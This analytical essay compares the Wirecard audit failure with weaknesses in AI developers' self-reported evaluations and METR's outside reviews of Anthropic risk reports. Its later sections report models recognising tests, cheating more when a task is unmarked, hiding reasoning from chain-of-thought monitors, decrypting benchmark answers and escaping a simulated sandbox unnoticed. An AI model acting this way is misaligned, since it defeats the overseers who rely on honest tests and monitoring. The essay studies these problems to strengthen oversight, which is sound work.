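In June 2020 the two new banks replied that the accounts did not exist and that the confirmations were fraudulent, according to Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*, an anonymous case study. On 22 June Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the EU markets regulator ESMA. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

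### The rule that would have caught it

In a procedure called confirmation, auditors write to an outside party, such as a bank, and ask it to confirm a fact about the company. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out the current American rules, which apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and replaced a standard more than 30 years old. These rules did not govern EY's audit in Germany, but they clearly show which step was missing.

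The auditor must choose what to confirm, and must send the request to the outside party and receive the answer directly. If the answer goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the sender to resend it to the auditor. An unsigned answer, or one from an unexpected address, may mean that someone intercepted the request. An oral answer does not count. The auditor may use an electronic service for these messages, but not if the company could override the service's safeguards.

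When an outside party holds a company's cash, auditors must ask that party to confirm the amount or look directly at records the party keeps. If a bank doesn't respond, for example, the auditor could view the account on the bank's secure website, but could not rely on a scan from the company.

The trustee's letters did not satisfy these rules, even though the trustee was outside the company and sent its figures to EY, because it was only an intermediary that said a bank had the money. The PCAOB tells auditors to seek confirmation from someone who knows the facts, and to take account of anything they learn about that person's motives or independence. KPMG asked for evidence that anyone had checked the trustee's reliability before appointing it, and received none. A blank form, on which the outside party fills in the amount itself, is usually stronger evidence than one that asks it to agree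 with a stated figure, but it would not have helped here because the trustee was supplying the figure anyway.

EY would have exposed the fraud if it had sent a request straight to the bank's central confirmation office, at an address EY had found for itself. If the bank had refused to discuss an account in the trustee's name, EY would have had no acceptable evidence for a very large part of the company's cash, and should not have given a clean opinion without finding some. During the audit of the 2016 accounts, either a refusal or a denial that the account existed would have raised the alarm about three years before the collapse.

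In March 2020, KPMG visited the bank and still received a false answer from a branch employee, which shows that whom an auditor asks matters as much as asking in person. KPMG was right to insist on written confirmation from the office responsible, although the pandemic delayed the reply until after its report.

### What the failure cost

In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, a category that includes listed companies. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that EY could still renew existing contracts. APAS found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports that APAS also sanctioned five current and former EY auditors, who faced fines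 of €23,000 to €300,000, and that seven others ended the proceedings against them by giving up their appointments as auditors.

A separate firm had audited Wirecard's Irish subsidiary, one of the companies that booked revenue from the partners, and had given it clean opinions for 2016 and 2017. The Irish regulator, IAASA (2023), fined the audit partner who signed those opinions €19,500, and he admitted the breaches. The subsidiary's figures fell within the full scope of EY's group audit, so EY still had to check them even though another firm had signed off on them.

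These fines are far smaller than the missing €1.9 billion. The ban and the loss of clients probably hurt EY more, and claims for damages could cost it even more. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that investors could not use a test case to settle common questions about EY's liability. Their lawyers now want to resume the suspended individual lawsuits, as *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in Munich in December 2022, and the court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

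In 2017, an auditor deciding whether to write to a bank would have had to weigh an awkward conversation with a client that month against uncertain penalties years later.

### Whether it matters that the company pays

Companies pay their auditors and may replace one who causes trouble. An obvious objection is that this makes audit opinions worth little, however good the rules are.

The Wirecard case is mixed evidence on whether auditors are less critical of companies that pay them. Wirecard paid both EY, which gave clean opinions, and KPMG, which refused to endorse the figures. KPMG had a one-off job, reported to the supervisory board and began with specific accusations to investigate. Those conditions may have mattered more than who paid, but one case isn't enough to tell.

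PCAOB inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounts may also have been right even where the auditor lacked enough evidence.

Audits do still remove errors. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that auditors made to Chinese companies' accounts before publication. Each correction removed a misstatement that investors would otherwise have seen. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners are probably more careful when a colleague is about to read their files, and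 newcomers probably notice what their predecessors missed. The companies paid their auditors throughout, so a second reader seems to help even when the conflict of interest remains.

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories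 cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that a company's power to choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the results, and that a regulator can correct much of the problem. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Financial auditors face lawsuits and inspections that the Gujarat auditors largely did not, so the conflict of interest may do less harm in financial audits.

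## AI developers' own test results and what retesting found

AI developers usually publish test results when they release a model, and outsiders can sometimes repeat the tests. Critics ran most of the well-known retests because they already suspected a problem, so the retests can't show how often developers get their results wrong. They are better evidence of how large the errors can be and what causes them.

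A company selling a model wants it to look capable. But the leading developers' own safety policies require stronger safeguards before they release a model with dangerous abilities, so a developer can also gain if its model looks weak on tests for those abilities. Both incentives can apply to the same skill, such as hacking or AI research, in different tests. They can skew results without anyone lying, because a team can spend months raising a score that will appear in advertisements and only a few days on a test it hopes the model will fail.

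### Tests that found too little ability

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, built a test called RE-Bench from seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the starting solution it was given, and 1 if it matches an expert.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a modified version of four of these tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. The new model scored 0.24 and its predecessor scored 0.21. METR had already obtained 0.51 from that predecessor on the same four tasks. The predecessor's scores therefore differed by 0.30 between the two testers, about ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's test.

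Anthropic said that its infrastructure differed from METR's and that the scores were "not directly comparable", but it did not give METR's figure. The gap may come partly from scoring, since METR sometimes counts the best of several runs, and partly from weaker elicitation, such as poorer tools or prompts. The system card has too little detail to determine how much each contributed.

RE-Bench was one of four tests that Anthropic used to judge whether the model was dangerously good at AI research. In another, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic's threshold was success in 20% of attempts. The model succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding four or fewer times in 30 attempts, so the test was too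 small to show whether the model's true rate was below the threshold.

All these scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's run logs, lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The table uses pass/fail scoring, so its figures aren't on the same scale as METR's 0.51.

An even larger gap appeared in hacking tests. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether language models can find and exploit flaws in software. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that in their current state they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Project Zero, a Google security research team, then reran some of the tests for *Project Naptime* (2024), letting the models reason step by step, run code, use a debugger and make several attempts. The top score on the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more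 data than its allotted memory can hold, rose from 5% to 100%.

Meta's scores did not support its conclusion, because a real attacker would have had the tools that Meta left out. The conclusion may still have been correct, since the models of 2024 were poor hackers by professional standards. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

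In 2025, Google DeepMind corrected its score on its only test of AI research ability. It had reported about 0.15, based on one attempt per task. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Which figure is more useful depends on how soon someone can recognize a failed attempt and try again. For hacking, the 65% is the better guide, because an attacker who can see at once that a break-in failed can try again. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, so the 10% is more useful in that case. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10%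 of the time. By 2025 it was reporting the average success rate of single attempts on its main software test.

### Tests that found too much

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

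OpenAI may have reported its 25% score on FrontierMath accurately, even though Epoch AI later measured a lower one. The o3 that OpenAI released was tuned for speed and everyday use and differed from the version tested in December. OpenAI had given the December version much more computing time, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. But a customer who took 25% as the released model's score was mistaken. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and answers, which Epoch AI disclosed only when OpenAI announced its result.

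Developers can also get a high score by testing many versions privately and publishing the best. The website Chatbot Arena rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the site let a few large developers test many private variants and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

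Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. Only a limited number of people vote on each one, so its rating differs from its true quality by a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3% chance of a rating at least two standard deviations too high. The chance that all 27 avoid such an error is 0.977^27, or about 54%, so the highest rating has about a 46% chance of being at least that much too high.

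The same reasoning gives the average error of the best variant. If Φ(z) is the chance that one variant's error is below z standard deviations, the chance that all *n* are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. For 27 variants, the average of that distribution is 2.0 standard deviations.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best rating, in standard deviations | Chance that the best rating is at least two standard deviations too high |
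|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |

If the standard deviation were 10 rating points, Meta could expect to gain 20 points without improving anything. Real variants differ in quality, so the highest-rated one is probably better than average, and luck then adds less than two standard deviations to its rating. The site could remove this gain from luck by discarding the votes that led to the choice and collecting new ones.

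Collecting new user votes on LMArena would not help to check a released model if the votes were for a different version. The Llama 4 variant that Meta advertised in April 2025 ranked second on the site, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

Reporting the best of 27 variants differs from counting the best of ten break-in attempts, because an attacker can use the attempt that succeeds, while a customer gets nothing from a lucky run of votes. In a danger test, a developer could exploit the same kind of luck by running the test several times and publishing the lowest average.

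### When silence is bad news

A reader who suspects a developer is hiding results could treat every missing result as a bad one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if buyers treat missing information this way, sellers have to reveal almost everything.

Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. Developers may stay silent but cannot lie, and readers know that all of them have a score. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume an average score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would do better to publish. Readers would then assume that the silent developers averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

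The argument fails if readers don't know whether a developer ran the test, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that 20% of developers never ran it, and that their models are of average safety. A silent developer may now have nothing to hide. Developers who did run the test publish only if their score is above some cut-off *t*, which must equal the score that readers assume when they see silence:

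t = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × t/100)

The numerator adds the scores of untested developers, who average 50, to those of developers hiding scores below *t*, who average half of *t*. The denominator is the share of all developers who stay silent. Solving for *t* gives about 31, so developers who score below 31 withhold their results and look the same as untested developers. Readers treat them as if they had scored 31, when they average about 15. If half of all developers never ran the test, the cut-off rises to 41.

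Both situations occur in AI. In 2025 Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for its ability to help with biological weapons and hacking, but did not publish the results. Readers knew the results existed, so a regulator could reasonably have presumed they were unfavourable unless Meta gave a good reason for withholding them. The private variants on Chatbot Arena are closer to Dye's case, since readers who did not know Meta had tested 27 variants could not ask about the other 26. If developers had to list their tests in a public registry, as drug companies must for many trials, readers could treat more missing results as bad news.

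Officials would still have to infer that unreported results are bad. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether volunteers make this inference. Those who received no information were not sceptical enough, and those who had bad information profited by withholding it.

### Models that recognise a test

An outsider who repeats a test can correct for poor tools or a lucky choice of variant, but still has to assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Evaluation awareness makes that assumption doubtful, even for a government body with direct access to the model.

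On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published findings from one of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. UK AISI therefore could not assume that the model had taken the scenario for real, so good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. However, the model may not have concluded that it was in a test or changed its behaviour.

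Testers often detect a model's awareness that it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness.

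Developers can check a model's internal activity, as well as its text, for signs that it is aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. Reviewers linked signs of awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found almost nothing in the system card on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to know how far to adjust the other results.

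In November 2026, an outsider tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

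Someone who saw only the 7% would have underestimated cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of five. But peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison covers a single artificial task, and the model may have suspected a test even without the added line, so the 34% doesn't measure cheating in ordinary use.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test was measuring moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap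 between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use is probably the most direct check on evaluation awareness, but normally only the developer can do this, because only the developer has records of how customers use its models. Regulators will therefore have to rely on less direct evidence.

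A model can also score higher because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. If an outsider repeated the test and the model did the same, the two scores would agree and both would be too high. A retest on fresh questions is therefore better evidence than an exact repetition.

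Evaluation awareness affects models from more than one company, and some developers acknowledge it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses the problem and describes monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests.

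An oversight body can still rely on a test in which a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, provided the model did not cheat. A model that breaks into a secure system during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on a model's failures at dangerous tasks and on estimates of how often it misbehaves.

### What reporting standards can fix

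Many of the disputes over these results began because readers lacked basic facts about the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to accompany every evaluation. Testers would state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

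Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 on each of these items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports did fairly well on what the testers had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They did much worse on access and resources (0.35) and on who had chosen and paid the testers (0.15). Google DeepMind's four documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the items, so the company could report much more fully than it sometimes did.

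STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological dangers, goes into more detail about the test itself. Developers who follow it report how the test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, which version of the model they tested, how they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same task. Similar details about RE-Bench would have let readers judge how much of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results came from scoring.

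A complete report also needs to state which runs a percentage covers. In one of UK AISI's December 2026 tests, Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better measure of its ability to escape unnoticed, while the 16% shows how often it did so when asked. UK AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

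Readers also need to know what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives such a threshold for a trial in which people spent 12 hours over two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic stated that the risk would be acceptable if the model improved their scores by a factor of no more than 2.8. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's staff averaged 27% and 57%, so scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model in both groups. Because Anthropic stated the threshold, readers can see the margin and judge whether 2.8 was too generous.

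Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found the system card for Mythos 5.2 less clear on this point. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained that readers could not tell how much higher the results would have had to be to reach it. Without that information, an official who can check the numbers still cannot check Anthropic's decision that the model was below the threshold.

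These standards make some omissions visible. If a developer leaves the space for the number of attempts blank, a regulator knows what to ask. But if the developer said it had tested only one variant, the form would not reveal 26 others. Staufer and colleagues also scored only how fully testers reported their work, so a badly designed test could satisfy the form as well as a good one, and a report that openly stated and justified the absence of any review could receive full marks for that item.

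Barnett and Thiergart would also have outside experts judge the developer's stated assumptions. This could have exposed the weakness in Meta's hacking tests, because an expert would have asked why the models had no debugger. Expert review would help less with evaluation awareness, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has shown its full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal also covers developers' claims about models they haven't built yet. Developers look for early signs of a dangerous ability and assume these will appear well before the ability itself, leaving time to stop. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to justify that assumption at present. A regulator who accepts a report that found no dangerous abilities in today's model should therefore ask for new tests after any substantial further training.

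## Outside reviews based on documents the developer supplied

An outsider who can't rerun a developer's tests can still examine the argument the developer bases on them. METR has done this since 2025 for Anthropic, which writes risk reports presenting its argument and evidence about how dangerous its models are. METR read several of these reports, usually including passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, asked questions, and published its opinion. It added some test results of its own, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

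### Checking the argument and the redactions

The first of these risk reports dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that conclusion but disputes parts of the reasoning.

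A reviewer can find gaps in a developer's argument by reading it carefully, without running the model. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4 had dangerous goals, it would need to devise a strategy for hiding them without writing down any of its thinking, which seemed beyond its ability. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could teach it not to mention such goals. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident that its monitoring would reveal a dangerous motive. METR still considered a hidden motive unlikely and thought the model was too limited to pose much risk.

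METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so it could also check whether the redactions misled the public. It considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any missing passage affected METR's own disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one. The most important concerned how the models differed, including an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4. METR agreed that competitors could benefit from these details, but persuaded Anthropic to say publicly that it had shared them with METR.

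Comparing the public report with the full draft covers only what the developer put in the draft. If Anthropic had left an awkward result out of the draft, METR would not have found it by comparing the two versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic also supplied information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether that information belonged in the public report.

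### What the answers could not prove

METR could not verify the computation figures. Anthropic explained how it had estimated them, but because the explanation and the figures came from the same company, their agreement was weak evidence that the figures were correct, like the match between Wirecard's books and its trustee's letters.

METR drew up an assurance checklist of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that nobody had seen it deliberately do badly in tests. METR tried to make false answers riskier for Anthropic by asking it to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

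If one in ten employees with relevant knowledge could and would contradict a particular false answer, interviewing one randomly chosen knowledgeable employee would expose it 10% of the time. Interviewing twenty would expose it about 88% of the time. METR's interview set a useful precedent but added little to the evidence.

METR's questions led to one important correction. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), the model may learn to leave out information that monitors need. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

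Anthropic had the records that revealed this error, and METR did not. A developer unwilling to check them could have repeated its first answer. When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

### The staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report focused on AI research, where a sufficiently capable model could speed up the creation of even more powerful ones. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR examined that survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section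 in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May 2026.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

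But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

The miscount affected only one answer in 16, but that answer came from someone whose first response had suggested a higher risk. METR had missed the error two months earlier, in its March review. It objected that Anthropic's phrase "0 of 16" overstated the result, yet wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned that this was wrong only when Anthropic told it. Reviewers who receive a summary of a survey can easily repeat the summary's mistakes.

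Even 16 genuine negative answers would have shown little, because the lowest option covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If every employee had privately put the chance at an alarming 40%, all of them would have ticked that box. METR considered this a significant flaw and recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR treated the small sample as a lesser problem. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and none had dissented, the result would still have been consistent with up to about 17% of all staff dissenting, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range but would not show whether those who answered "unlikely" meant 1% or 49%.

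The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the danger level in question. The table containing the crucial question said it covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only answers that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

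METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately. In one of its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that people who use these tools every day can be badly wrong about how the tools affect their work. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6, because the programmers overestimated AI.

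Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

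### A correct conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the original risk report had been its only source.

Part of the additional evidence came from METR's own tests. METR had measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, judged by how long they take people, and had early results from another test, MirrorCode. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately supplied more information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used it. METR found this helpful, but still needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

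An official deciding whether to allow a release would not have had evidence from months of public use. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds to release the model in February. If a developer uses a model only internally, such evidence may never exist.

The March sabotage review had a similar weakness. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have made the model look better behaved in Anthropic's tests than it was. METR and other outsiders had also seen misbehaviour that those tests missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although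 it checked the two models differently.

METR asked more than two dozen questions for that review, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

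METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one on the risk report as it first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. In the second May version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscount and rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. METR recommends the first version, which still treats the miscount as a significant issue. An official who wants to know how reliable a developer's first drafts are should follow that advice, because a corrected report doesn't show how much correction it needed.

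### Reviews that Anthropic could veto

The most limited review came out on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in that report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR had received less evidence than in March about a risk that Anthropic now considered greater. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced employee-like access for a METR team, but the three reviewers had started under the older terms.

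The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to redact any part of it or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Check before publication, understood to be for confidential information | None |
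| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions and METR's own tests | Redaction and general veto | One passage reworded to reveal less about training |
| May 2026 | Public report, non-public supplement, answers to questions and METR's own tests | Redaction and general veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and general veto | No redactions, but minor changes after feedback |

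Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic did not rewrite these reviews, because it let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. A company using its veto to protect its reputation would have been tempted to block that finding. But reviewers who know that a company can veto their work may soften it before the company sees it, and a statement that nothing was redacted can't rule that out.

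The veto was less dangerous in March and May because Anthropic let METR say publicly, during the work, that it was reviewing the reports, so readers could have asked why if a review had not appeared. METR wanted to replace the general veto with a check for sensitive information only. For METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

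### The four-company pilot

In early 2026 METR also tried a broader kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk from the AI agents each company was using internally, whether or not the public had access to them, instead of reviewing a company's argument about one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four.

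The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after hearing their comments. However, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective and that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any notice in the text.

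METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. METR has reason to protect these relationships because the companies also give it access to their models and tokens (the units in which developers measure AI use) for its research.

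Many careful authors would drop a weak and marginal claim, so METR's choices may have been right in each case. But if it applied this standard more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report as a whole would be too favorable. The report also describes the four companies together without comparing them, which gives a regulator little guidance on which one needs stricter supervision.

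### How silent exit changes what readers see

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn. The public report doesn't indicate that any company did so, but readers couldn't have known if one had.

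This can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 companies enter such assessments and 300 have a serious problem. Half of those 300 leave, and 10% of the other 700 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage. Of the 780 that remain, 150 (19%) have a serious problem. A reader who took them as typical of all the companies that entered would put the rate at 19% instead of 30%, even if every published finding were correct.

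Of the 220 companies that left, 150 (68%) had a serious problem. If METR announced each departure, readers would have good reason to be suspicious, so companies would want to leave silently or not take part at all. When companies leave silently, readers face the problem Dye described.

METR could reduce the distortion by publishing the list of participants before the work starts, much as medical researchers register a trial before it begins. If that would scare companies away, METR could at least say afterwards how many had left, without naming them. Readers would then know whether four out of four companies had stayed or four out of seven.

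The possibility of silent exit can also affect the findings about companies that stay. An evaluator that knows a company can leave has a reason to avoid disputes over redactions or harsh wording. This effect could be present even if no company left, so counting departures would not reveal it.

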